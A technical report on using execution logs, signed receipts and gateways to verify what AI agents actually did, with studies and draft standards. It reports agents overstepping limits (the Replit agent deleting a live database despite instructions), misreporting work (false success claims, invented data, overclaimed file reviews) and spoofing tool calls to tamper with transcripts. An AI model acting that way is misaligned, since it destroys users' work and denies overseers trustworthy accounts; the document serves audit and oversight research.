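# Execution logs and signed receipts as evidence of what an AI agent did

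## Why an agent's report is not enough, and what a signed record adds

An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it. The model works on a task by calling tools, such as a database, a mail server or a drone's autopilot, and when it stops, it usually writes a report of what it did. An execution log covers the same work, but ordinary software, rather than the model, writes it while the operations run. Some systems also sign the record of each tool call cryptographically, so that other people can check it for later changes. Engineers call this signed record a receipt. The practical question is whether logs and receipts can replace the agent's own report as evidence of whether a job got done. This question matters most in military use, where the action is often physical, the network often fails and an enemy can capture the equipment.

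### The Replit incident of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who sell subscription software, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr, it deleted the live database anyway, including 1,206 executive records and about 1,196 company profiles.

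Afterwards the agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, so Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. But the rollback did work, as Lemkin reported in a post included in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

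Information about the backups was already public. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written on behalf of Replit's database supplier, Neon, had explained that every checkpoint saved the database along with the code, and that Neon typically kept the history of changes for up to seven days. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide also listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Masad's explanation, in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, was that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Outsiders cannot tell whether the agent tried a restore and misread the result or never tried one, because Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of events. An execution log would settle this by showing either a failed restore command or no restore command.

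The agent's true and false statements sounded equally confident, and nothing in the wording distinguished them. Its error about the backups was too pessimistic, but reports can also err in the more familiar, optimistic direction. Shortly before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and false results for a unit test (an automated check on one piece of code). Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage instead of relying on it.

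### How a tool call works, and where a false report can enter

A language model produces text and nothing else. It "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Other software, called the harness or runtime, turns some of that text into action, and the work goes round in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool accepts.
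2. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model either asks for another call or writes its final report, and the loop ends.

OpenAI documents essentially the same sequence for its own models. In one common variation, the model's provider runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the operator (the party that runs the agent) only reads the results.

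A false report can enter between steps 2 and 3 if the model requests a tool call that never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, using a harness that stopped at the first line marked as the final answer. In one experiment, 469 runs by proprietary models contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written the request and the final answer in a single response, so the harness took the answer and dropped the request. The answer then often gave a result the model had predicted, such as a temperature that no weather service had supplied. Fabrication of this kind occurred in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These are old models, and the rates depend as much on the harness as on the models. One model issued calls in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% under a standard calling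 interface. This fault is easy to detect from a log, which has no entry for the call.

Step 2 can also go wrong in a way that is hard to spot in a log. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for factory data that had to report defects at a bonding station. The model made up a plausible identifier for the station. The query ran and returned zero rows, and the agent reported excellent quality with no defects. In a controlled experiment with 72 such calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. A log would accurately record the call and its empty result, so a reader would find the mistake only by checking the identifier used in the call.

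The harness carries out steps 3 and 4. The model receives only the tool's description and the result that the harness passes on, so a faulty or malicious harness can give it a false result. The report will then be false even if the model repeats that result exactly. The same harness often writes the log. In step 5, the model may write a summary that goes beyond the results, even if every result is correct. Most of the recent measurements concern this last step.

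### How often reports are false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. Part of the evidence comes from AppWorld, a test suite in which agents handle a simulated person's mail, payments and shopping. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, and programmed tests check what actually changed. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had filled in that field, it had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%), and the rate ranged from 67% to 89% depending on the model. These figures cover two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two write "success" whenever they finish, which gives no information about whether they succeeded. The models, including GPT-4o, are several generations behind the current ones.

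Advani's other data set has newer models, though still not current ones. It consists of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark, 1,730 of which failed. In 616 of those failures, about 36%, the agent claimed in its closing message that the job was done. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The 616 cases make up about 6% of all conversations, which is probably the fairer number for someone wondering how often a message of success is false.

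The rate also varied by setting. False success made up 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the system. It made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani offers the independent check only as a hypothesis for the lower rate, since there was only one such domain and it may differ in other ways. If the hypothesis is correct, an independent check reduces false claims as well as catching them.

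Current models still have this problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, review sets of files. The sets were a software backlog, a collection of proofs and three code repositories, and each fitted into the model's working memory. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the model through a tool, which is a very lenient test. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Only about a fifth admitted it. The share of incomplete reviews that misled, by false claim or omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

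Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. But the researchers designed the five scenarios to make thoroughness difficult, after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying these rates to agent work in general.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the better guide to ordinary work. The researchers sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and compared each claim with the records of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37.24%), the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. This measure is broad and includes both miscounted to-do lists and failed deliveries. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims,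 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

Many of these claims came with real evidence. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the requested change never arrived. Another reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the previous version. Every tool call in these cases happened, so a full set of receipts would have confirmed the tests, the push and the health check even though the reports were wrong.

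Developers notice some inaccurate reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. Inaccurate self-reporting by the agent figured in 22.58% of them, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. The count excludes false reports that nobody challenged.

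A second model can check the transcript for false claims, but results have varied. Advani tested five models as judges under several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the customer-service data, even with the full task specification, largely because the judges took a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Yang and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and a checklist of known reporting faults. Their detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Both the model and the method probably contributed to the improvement, since the detector compares each claim with the work records.

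That method works only while the records are genuine, and an agent that can write to its log can falsify it, just as it can falsify a report. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

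### The cryptographic tools

Cryptography offers several ways to make tampering visible, all of which start from the hash, a short fingerprint of data. Under the standard hash function SHA-256, the word "hello" has a 64-character fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba, while the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A receipt can therefore hold the hash of a long file instead of the file itself, and anyone who later obtains the file can check that its hash matches. A typical receipt contains the name of the tool, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.

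A hash conceals its input only if the input is hard to guess. If a field can hold only "approved" or "denied", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A hash stored next to the data also doesn't reveal tampering by itself, because whoever edits the data can compute a new hash.

A hash chain makes edits harder to hide because each entry in the log contains the hash of the entry before it. For example, a log might have three entries: query the customer table, delete the customer table, send a report. If someone rewrites the middle entry as "back up the customer table", its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the last entry. To conceal the edit, they must also rewrite the last entry, or every later entry in a longer log. A party that controls the whole file can do this quickly.

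The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone else, which is called a checkpoint. If the operator sends a customer the hash of the third entry at noon, any later change to the first three entries will produce a different hash, and the customer can see the mismatch. Entries written after noon can still be changed without detection until the next checkpoint, a gap that could last the entire flight for a drone out of radio contact.

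Chains and checkpoints do not establish who wrote an entry. That requires a key. One common method is an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a secret key that the writer and the checker share. Suppose a harness shares a key with an auditor and attaches an HMAC to the entry "payment of $500 sent". The auditor can confirm that the entry is authentic but cannot prove it to a court, because the auditor holds the same key and could have made an equally valid code for "payment of $5,000 sent".

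A digital signature removes that difficulty by using two keys. The harness signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to forge one. HMACs need less computation and suffice where the party checking the log has no reason to forge it. A dispute between parties that do not trust each other requires a signature. Neither method proves that the right party used the key. If an agent can run commands on the machine where the harness stores its private key, the agent may be able to sign receipts as well.

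*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) describes one of the first full designs for a log whose earlier entries stay protected after an intruder takes over the machine. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted server. After each entry, it hashes the current key to make the next one, then erases the old key. An intruder who seizes the machine after entry 1,000 gets the key for entry 1,001 and can forge everything from that entry on, but can't reverse the hash to recover the keys needed to forge earlier entries.

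A writer can use a trusted timestamp to prove that a record existed by a certain time. The writer sends the record's hash to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. A 14:05 timestamp on a receipt proves that the receipt existed by then, but the event it describes may have happened hours earlier or not at all. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta worked out the idea in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), where they also considered an authority that cheats by back-dating. One of their solutions was to link the certificates in a hash chain, so that each contains a hash derived from the one before. To insert a back-dated certificate, the authority would have to alter certificates that other customers already hold.

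Checking one entry in a long chain against a distant checkpoint means recomputing every link in between. The Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, makes this much faster. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, AB and CD, then hashes those two together into a single root. To prove that C is in the log, the keeper supplies two values, the hash of D and the hash of the pair AB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D's hash to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the outcome with the root.

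Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of n entries contains about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A transparency log is a public, append-only log built on a Merkle tree. Its operator periodically publishes the tree's root and a short proof that the new tree adds to the old one without changing existing entries. Outside witnesses confirm the roots they have seen, which makes it hard for the operator to show one history to a customer and another to a regulator. Proving that something is absent from the log requires other methods.

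### Three questions to put to any record

The tools above are good at showing whether a record was changed (its integrity), but only if the signing key and the checkpoints are out of reach of anyone who would gain from changing it. If an operator signs its own log and keeps its own checkpoints, a customer has to trust the operator not to have altered the log.

Valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain do not show that a log is complete. If the agent acts by a route that no software records, the action never enters the log and leaves no gap in the chain. Completeness depends on whether every call must pass through a component that records it, or whether a second party keeps its own record of the same run for comparison.

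A signature can show that a log entry hasn't changed since it was signed, but not whether the entry was true when written. For example, a mail tool may return "sent" once its own server has accepted a message, and the recipient's server may then discard it. The receipt for that call is authentic, but it doesn't prove that the message was delivered. Whether to trust an entry's content depends on what its writer could observe and whether the writer had any reason to record something else.

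## Receipts signed by the agent's own software: NabaOS

The simplest place to sign a receipt is in the harness, which already runs every tool call and handles every result. NabaOS, an open-source agent runtime, signs receipts there. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (March 2026), Basu described the design and tested whether receipts could expose false statements in an agent's answers.

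### How NabaOS makes and checks a receipt

Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice. The model requests an email search, and the harness runs the search in an isolated environment. The harness then writes a receipt, signs it with an HMAC key that the model never sees, and stores it locally. The receipt contains:

- an identifier for the receipt
- the name of the tool
- a hash of the inputs
- a hash of the raw output
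- the number of results, here 3
- "facts" taken from the output, such as the sender "Alice" and the subject "Deadline update"
- the time of the call and how long it took
- the HMAC

A small program written for each tool picks out the facts for the receipt, using fixed rules. In the plugin format described in the NabaOS manual, the plugin's author lists the fields that go into the receipt. A plugin that reads image files, for example, lists the file's hash, dimensions and number of layers. The receipt can't confirm or refute a claim about anything the author left off the list.

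Next, the harness gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier, and tells it to label each factual claim in its answer by source and to cite the receipt. Basu took the labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies knowledge by how people come to have it. A verification engine then checks each claim according to its label:

- **Direct tool output** ("Alice sent three emails"): the engine finds the cited receipt, checks its HMAC, and compares the count and facts with the claim.
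- **Inference** ("Alice seems worried"): the engine checks only that the underlying facts exist, in this case that there are emails from Alice.
- **Absence** ("no emails matched"): the engine checks that the tool returned zero results.
- **Outside source** ("according to Reuters"): the engine checks that the agent fetched a page from that source.
- **No evidence**: the engine marks the claim as unverifiable.

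Suppose the search returned three emails and the model writes that Alice sent five. The engine finds the receipt, recomputes the HMAC to confirm that the receipt is genuine, and compares 5 with the stored count of 3. Because the numbers differ, the user gets the answer with a warning, or no answer if the operator has chosen the strict setting. If the model had cited a search that never ran, the engine would find no receipt with that identifier. The engine can also find receipts that the answer never mentions, which could reveal an unreported deletion.

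The system relies on the model to supply the labels. Basu found that Claude models did so about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The engine treats an unlabelled answer as having no evidence. A dishonest model could also label an inference as direct output. According to Basu, the engine can still detect invented calls, wrong counts and false claims of absence without labels by comparing the answer with the receipts.

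The receipt's standard fields prove that the harness made a call and got some output back, but they don't show whether the call succeeded. Someone checking whether a job got done would need that information, which a tool's author could add to the extracted facts.

The signature formula also omits the result count and the extracted facts, which are the values the engine compares with the answer. Basu prints the formula as HMAC-SHA256 over the identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash and time, but writes that the signature covers "the receipt fields" and lists the result count among the values that nobody can change without invalidating it. Under the printed formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 and the HMAC would still verify, so the false report of five emails would pass.

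An auditor who had kept the raw output could catch the edit by checking the output against its hash and recounting. The receipt alone isn't enough, since it holds the hash but not the output. The printed formula may simplify what the code does, and adding the missing fields would be easy. ZeroClaw, another agent runtime, adopted Basu's idea, and the formula in its *Tool Receipts* documentation covers the full arguments and result.

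### The test on 1,800 synthetic answers

Basu built a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios, 450 each in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Each scenario has a request, simulated tool outputs and an answer. In 600 scenarios the answer is correct. In the other 1,200, Basu took a correct answer and inserted a falsehood, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". NabaOS detected 91% of the falsehoods, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. It did better than all five baselines:

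| Method | How it works | Detected | False alarms | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | The user gets the answer as written | 0% | 0% | none |
| Pattern rules | Fixed rules look for mismatched numbers and suspect citations | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |
| Asking twice | Software flags claims that differ between two answers | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Text similarity | Software flags claims that don't resemble the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
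| Trained classifier | A small model predicts falsehood from features of the answer | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| NabaOS | The engine compares claims with receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |

These baselines are fairly weak. None of them uses a capable model to compare the answer with the tool output claim by claim, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues' detector does. Basu limited most of the baselines to methods that need no extra model call, to keep the speed comparison fair.

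The results also varied with the kind of falsehood:

| Falsehood | Example | NabaOS | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented call | The answer cites a search that never ran | 94.2% | 65% |
| False absence | "Nothing found", when the tool returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | The answer gives a different sender or price | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | Five emails instead of three | 87.6% | 71% |
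| Inference stated as fact | "Alice is worried", as if an email had said so | 82.3% | 72% |
| Invented source | The answer cites a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

These figures don't match the headline rate of 91%. Each type has 200 cases, so the overall rate should be the average of the six, which is 87.2%. The four languages divide the same 1,200 cases equally, so their rates should have the same average, but they average 90.8%. The rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of cases, since 94.2% of 200 is 188.4. They may be averages over repeated runs, or Basu may have counted claims instead of scenarios.

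The figure for invented calls is also odd because the engine should have caught every one. Basu calls this detection deterministic, since the engine looks up an identifier and either finds a receipt or doesn't, and Basu made the test cases by inserting identifiers that matched no call. The missing 5.8% probably arose before the lookup, when the software had to work out which claims the answer made and which receipt each one relied on. That step requires interpreting language, and the lookup can only test the claims that the software has identified. Basu traces some errors in Chinese to this kind of misinterpretation, because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and the engine sometimes misread them.

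The benchmark also favors NabaOS, because most of the inserted falsehoods contradict a value that the receipt records. False reports in practice are often subtler, such as the one Yang and colleagues found involving a push to the wrong repository.

### Matching prose to receipts in live runs

Tests of a later system give some idea of how well the method works on answers that models wrote themselves. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, ran two small open models against real tool servers and made some calls fail, so that the models had a chance to claim success falsely. Of the 60 resulting answers, 26 contained a claim that the receipts did not support. The checker caught 25 of them but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 38%.

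Six of the false alarms came from tools whose names the checker didn't recognise, such as one for running database queries. The other seven came from true sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed", which it misread as claims of success. Maxwell accepts the high rate because a false alarm leads to one retry, while a missed falsehood can corrupt later work. That reasoning suits software that can query the model again, but a human operator who gets warnings on more than a third of accurate reports will probably start ignoring the warnings.

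The same checker judged 58% of the 60 answers correctly without receipts and 77% with them. But a general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, given a list of the tools that had run, judged 80% correctly, which is too close to 77% to be a meaningful difference in a sample this small. The benefit seems to come from having a genuine list of calls to check answers against, whichever software does the checking.

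Maxwell's receipts also record whether a tool succeeded, in a separate field from whether it ran. The checker can therefore distinguish a request that the server rejected from a call that ran and failed, and neither can support a claim of completion. Maxwell writes that the NabaOS runtime does not check an agent's prose against its receipts. Basu's paper describes such a check, so the published software may lack part of the system that Basu tested.

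### Who has reason to believe the receipt

NabaOS protects an owner from the model's mistakes but not from the operator, because anyone who can check an HMAC can also make one. An operator that ran 600 searches and wanted to bill for 1,000 could sign 400 extra receipts, and they would all pass verification. Anyone who stole the key could also forge receipts. A drone that signed its records this way would have to carry the key, so an enemy who recovered the aircraft could sign any record it might have produced.

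ZeroClaw's documentation states that a third party cannot verify its receipts. ZeroClaw generates a new key each time its main process starts and holds it only in memory. This makes the key harder to steal, but after a restart nobody, including the owner, can verify the older receipts. Receipts of this kind can catch a false claim during a conversation, but they are no use in an investigation a month later.

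Maxwell instead uses digital signatures, which outsiders can check, and keeps the signing key in a separate process from the agent. But the operator still holds that key, and a harness that writes false records will produce valid signatures on them. *CATP* (2026), which describes a system for authorising and auditing agents' actions, acknowledges that a signed receipt can't independently prove that the host machine was honest or that it carried out the steps in the stated order.

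One modest improvement is to show where each result came from. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, the component that signs the records marks results reported by the agent's own process differently from those reported by a separate program that ran the call. A reader can then give less weight to results the agent's own process reported.

Basu also describes the set of receipts as complete, because the harness makes exactly one for each tool call. This holds only for calls the harness runs. When NabaOS hands a task to an outside agent such as Manus, it has no access to that agent's internal calls and makes no receipts for them. It instead opens the web pages the agent cited, repeats calculations and checks that dates are plausible, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. These checks test the agent's answer but don't establish what the agent did.

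### Receipts against zero-knowledge proofs

Basu presents receipts as the practical alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which can let a company show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters or requiring the checker to rerun it. Basu objects to these proofs partly because of the time and hardware they need. Of two published systems, zkAgent takes minutes per query and zkLLM runs thousands of times slower than the model alone. Both usually need specialised hardware, while NabaOS adds less than 15 milliseconds on any machine.

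The proofs may get faster as they improve. Basu's other objection is stronger because it would still hold if they did. A model can run correctly and still produce a falsehood, so a proof that it wrote "five emails" doesn't show that there were five. For an owner who runs an agent on their own computer and wants to catch its errors, receipts are clearly the better choice.

The argument is weaker when the operator is under suspicion, because a zero-knowledge proof, unlike an HMAC, can convince someone who distrusts the operator. Basu sets aside the risk that an operator might secretly substitute a different model, arguing that users of a personal assistant rarely worry about it. But an armed force that had tested and approved one version of a model would have good reason to worry. Basu notes that the two methods could be combined, with the proof covering the model and the receipts covering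 its claims.

The comparison also omits the most obvious middle option, an ordinary digital signature, which is fast enough to use on every call, as Maxwell's system shows. For a dispute over which tools an agent called, a signature provides most of what an HMAC lacks without the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

### A valid receipt for a false response

Every receipt the harness makes depends on what the tool returned. In Basu's benchmark, claims that NabaOS rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from incorrect tool outputs. A simulated mailbox rarely returns false information, so that small error rate may not carry over to real services.

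Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, studied what happens when a service does mislead an agent. They set up copies of seven kinds of website and gave agents 519 tasks, running each task once on the normal site and once with a deliberate fault. In one group of faults, the site returned a success message but changed nothing on the server. They scored each run by the server's final state, regardless of what the agent claimed.

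An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop, a task it had completed on the normal site. This time it submitted the return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status. The researchers designed every fault so that a competent user could notice it and work around it, and in this case reopening the order would have been enough.

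Six agents made 504 runs with forged success responses, and 70% of those runs failed. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The forgery did not cause all of these failures, since the same agents failed about 44% of tasks on the normal sites. Across every kind of fault, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. The models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer current. On a sample of 140 tasks, the faults lowered people's success rate at the first attempt by 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the agents on the full set.

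Yin and colleagues did not test receipts, but a harness that issued them would have hashed the forged response, recorded a successful call and signed the record. The agent's claim that it had returned the item would have matched the receipt. Requiring the shop to sign its responses would have exposed this forgery, which never came from the shop's server, but would not have helped if the server had reported success by mistake.

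The receipts would still have shown that the agent never looked at the order again. A reader who wants evidence of completion can ask for two receipts, one for the action and one for a later call that reads the resulting state. If the agent had reopened the order, the second receipt would have contained the unchanged status and contradicted the claim. This works only if the second call reads the true state, which for a physical action may require a sensor separate from the device that carried out the command.

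### EC-Agent: tying each claim to its source and steps

NabaOS compares a claim with a few extracted values. In October, *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EC-Agent, which instead records exactly where each claim came from. EC-Agent addresses a weakness in systems that store an agent's citations separately from its log of steps. Suppose an agent reads Monday's stock list and reports that 40 spare rotors are available, and someone later replaces the citation with Tuesday's list. Tuesday's list is genuine and the log is intact, so each record looks valid by itself, but the claim now cites a source the agent never used.

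EC-Agent prevents this by building a receipt for each claim from four parts:

1. the claim's hash and its exact position in the recorded answer
2. the passages that support it, each with its document, position, hash and exact wording
3. a hash of the ordered list of steps up to and including the answer
4. a hash that identifies the run and the versions of the documents the agent had access to

The software hashes all of these together into one value. To check a receipt, a verifier extracts the claim from the recorded answer again, rereads the passage in the right version of the document, and recomputes every hash. Swapping Monday's list for Tuesday's changes the second part, so the combined value no longer matches.

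The researchers tested ten kinds of substitution, with 128 attempts at each, by moving claims, passages and step records between answers, runs and document versions. EC-Agent caught 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions, including every attempt to swap in another document or version. A system that stored citations and steps separately caught 18% of the attempts to attach a receipt to a different claim, and giving both records the same run number raised this only to 23%. When the researchers removed one of EC-Agent's checks, detection of the matching attack fell to between 2% and 6%, so each check was necessary. The checks take about two milliseconds in total, but running the whole task again to compare the steps takes about 17 seconds.

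A second test showed that this establishes little about whether a claim is true. The researchers took 16 valid receipts and damaged each in nine ways, for example by altering a quotation or reordering the steps. EC-Agent rejected all 144 damaged receipts. They also gave each of the 16 a misleading claim that shared many words with its source, and EC-Agent accepted all 16. Its basic check counts a claim as supported if the passage contains either the claim itself or just half of its distinct words. A source stating that "the shipment left the depot on Tuesday" would therefore count as support for the claim that "the shipment never left the depot on Tuesday", since it contains six of the claim's seven distinct words.

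Hu and colleagues designed those 16 claims to pass, to show that a record can be intact without supporting the claim. They then tried stricter rules, which compare numbers, names and dates and look for opposites such as "opened" and "closed". On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled, checking only that the receipt was valid accepted 94% of the unsupported claims, the basic word test accepted 32%, and the stricter rules accepted 7%. The stricter rules also rejected slightly more of the supported claims.

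Hu and colleagues assume that the harness and its logger accurately record what the agent saw and did. The software hashes the steps only after the agent has answered, so a logger could add a false step before then and still produce a consistent receipt. The hash also uses no secret key, so anyone able to replace the entire record could do so unnoticed unless a checkpoint is held elsewhere. The researchers leave protection against such tampering to outside measures, and suggest a signed append-only log, an event source that authenticates itself, or hardware that attests to the software it is running.

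## Receipts signed at a gateway: the draft internet standards of 2026

NabaOS and EC-Agent depend on the agent's own software to write an accurate record. An operator can reduce that dependence by putting a gateway between the agent and its tools. This separate program forwards each tool call, returns the response and signs a receipt with a key that the agent's software doesn't hold. If the model reports a call it never made, or the harness alters a result before the model reads it, the gateway's record can show the discrepancy.

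The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, makes a gateway easy to add. Under MCP, an agent requests a list of tools from a tool server, then sends messages that name a tool and its arguments, and the server returns the result. All servers use the same message format, so one gateway can work in front of any of them. The agent connects to the gateway as it would to a tool server.

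In *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*, Jongerius describes trying this on GitHub's tool server with an open-source gateway from the Agent Receipts project. Jongerius found two bugs during the session and reported both through the gateway, so reporting them also produced receipts.

The project also offers code that developers can build directly into an agent. Agent Receipts (2026) warns that the simplest examples keep the signing key inside the agent's process, where anyone who can run code could forge receipts. For real use, it recommends that the agent's software only send events to a separate program, which signs them. This protects the key, but compromised software could still send a false event for signing.

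Two draft standards define formats for receipts. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt that records whether a gateway allowed a call. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) defines one that records whether the call succeeded.

Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual draft has no standing as a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted either one. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. The latest version of Farley's draft dates from August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027. The latest version of the XAIP draft dates from 2 July 2026 and expires on 3 January 2027. Farley lists eleven implementations,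 eight of them from Farley's own organisation.

### What each receipt records

| | Farley's decision receipt | XAIP execution receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The gateway or other software that applied the access rules | The agent that ran the tool |
| Other party | The agent's trust level and a session number, both optional | The caller that delegated the work |
| Tool | Name | Name |
| Input and output | Optional hash | A hash of each |
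| Outcome | Allow, deny, rate limit or require approval | Success, true or false |
| Explanation | Optional reason code and hash of the access rules | Type of failure: timeout, validation or error |
| Time | When the signer created the receipt | When the call finished, and how long it took |
| Link to the previous receipt | Optional | None |
| Signatures from others | Optional, on supporting evidence | Optional, from the caller |

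A gateway using Farley's format decides whether to allow a call before the call runs. Suppose an agent on a military vehicle asks to send a resupply order, the gateway allows it, and the radio link then fails. The receipt marked "allow" is genuine, although the order never left the vehicle. Farley warns that such a receipt records "permission, not performance" and recommends a separate receipt once the call returns. But none of the draft's six receipt types is designed for this, so each implementer would have to design one.

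A decision receipt can also be vague. It has no field for the agent's name, and Farley forbids including the arguments of the call. Without the optional hash, a receipt might show only that some agent had permission to use a tool called "deploy", but not what the agent deployed. The hash of the access rules is more informative, because if the operator publishes the rules, an outsider can recompute the hash and confirm which version applied.

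The XAIP receipt comes closer to evidence of completion, but its success field is true whenever the call met "the agent's success criterion". The agent's side sets that criterion and signs the result. The field would have been true for the forged shop response that Yin and colleagues tested.

When a call returns nothing, XAIP sets the output hash to the hash of empty data, which begins e3b0c442. A reader who finds this hash next to "success: true" knows that the call produced no output, even without access to the data.

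### One receipt, step by step

The XAIP draft includes a complete example with real hashes and signatures, which developers can use to test their software. In the example, an orchestrator agent asks a translator agent to translate "hello" into Japanese.

1. **Hash the data.** The translator's software puts the input's fields in alphabetical order, `{"target":"ja","text":"hello"}`, and computes a SHA-256 hash that begins a1f15dbb. The output is five Japanese characters, and its hash begins 125aeadf.
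2. **Fix the order.** The software sorts the receipt's ten signed fields alphabetically and removes the spaces between them. Otherwise two programs could write the same facts as different strings of bytes, and the signature would fail. With the hashes shortened, the result is:

```
{"agentDid":"did:web:translator.example",
"callerDid":"did:web:orchestrator.example",
"failureType":"","formatVersion":"1","latencyMs":142,
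"resultHash":"125aeadf…","success":true,
"taskHash":"a1f15dbb…",
"timestamp":"2026-07-02T01:23:45.678Z",
"toolName":"translate"}
```

   The line breaks are only for reading. The software signs a single unbroken line.

3. **Sign.** The translator signs this line with its private key under Ed25519, a widely used signature method. The signature is 64 bytes long and begins 1fbf11f9. Ed25519 does its own hashing, so the software signs the line itself and not a hash of it.
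4. **Co-sign.** The orchestrator signs the same line with its own key, which gives a signature beginning 5dadd877.
5. **Link.** XAIP has no field for this step, but Farley's format does. Under Farley's rule, the software would hash the whole receipt, signatures included, and put that hash among the signed fields of the next receipt.
6. **Verify.** A checker rebuilds the line from the fields it received, obtains both public keys and tests both signatures. It then hashes the whole receipt and compares the result with the link in the next one.

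Now suppose someone changes one character, so that the call appears to have taken 143 milliseconds instead of 142. The rebuilt line no longer matches what the two agents signed, and both signatures fail. Other changes have different effects:

| Change | Translator's signature | Orchestrator's signature | Link in next receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 becomes 143 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 142 becomes 143, and the translator signs again | Passes | Fails | Fails |
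| Someone edits the optional tool description, which XAIP leaves unsigned | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "hello" becomes "Hello" in a stored copy of the input | Passes | Passes | Passes |

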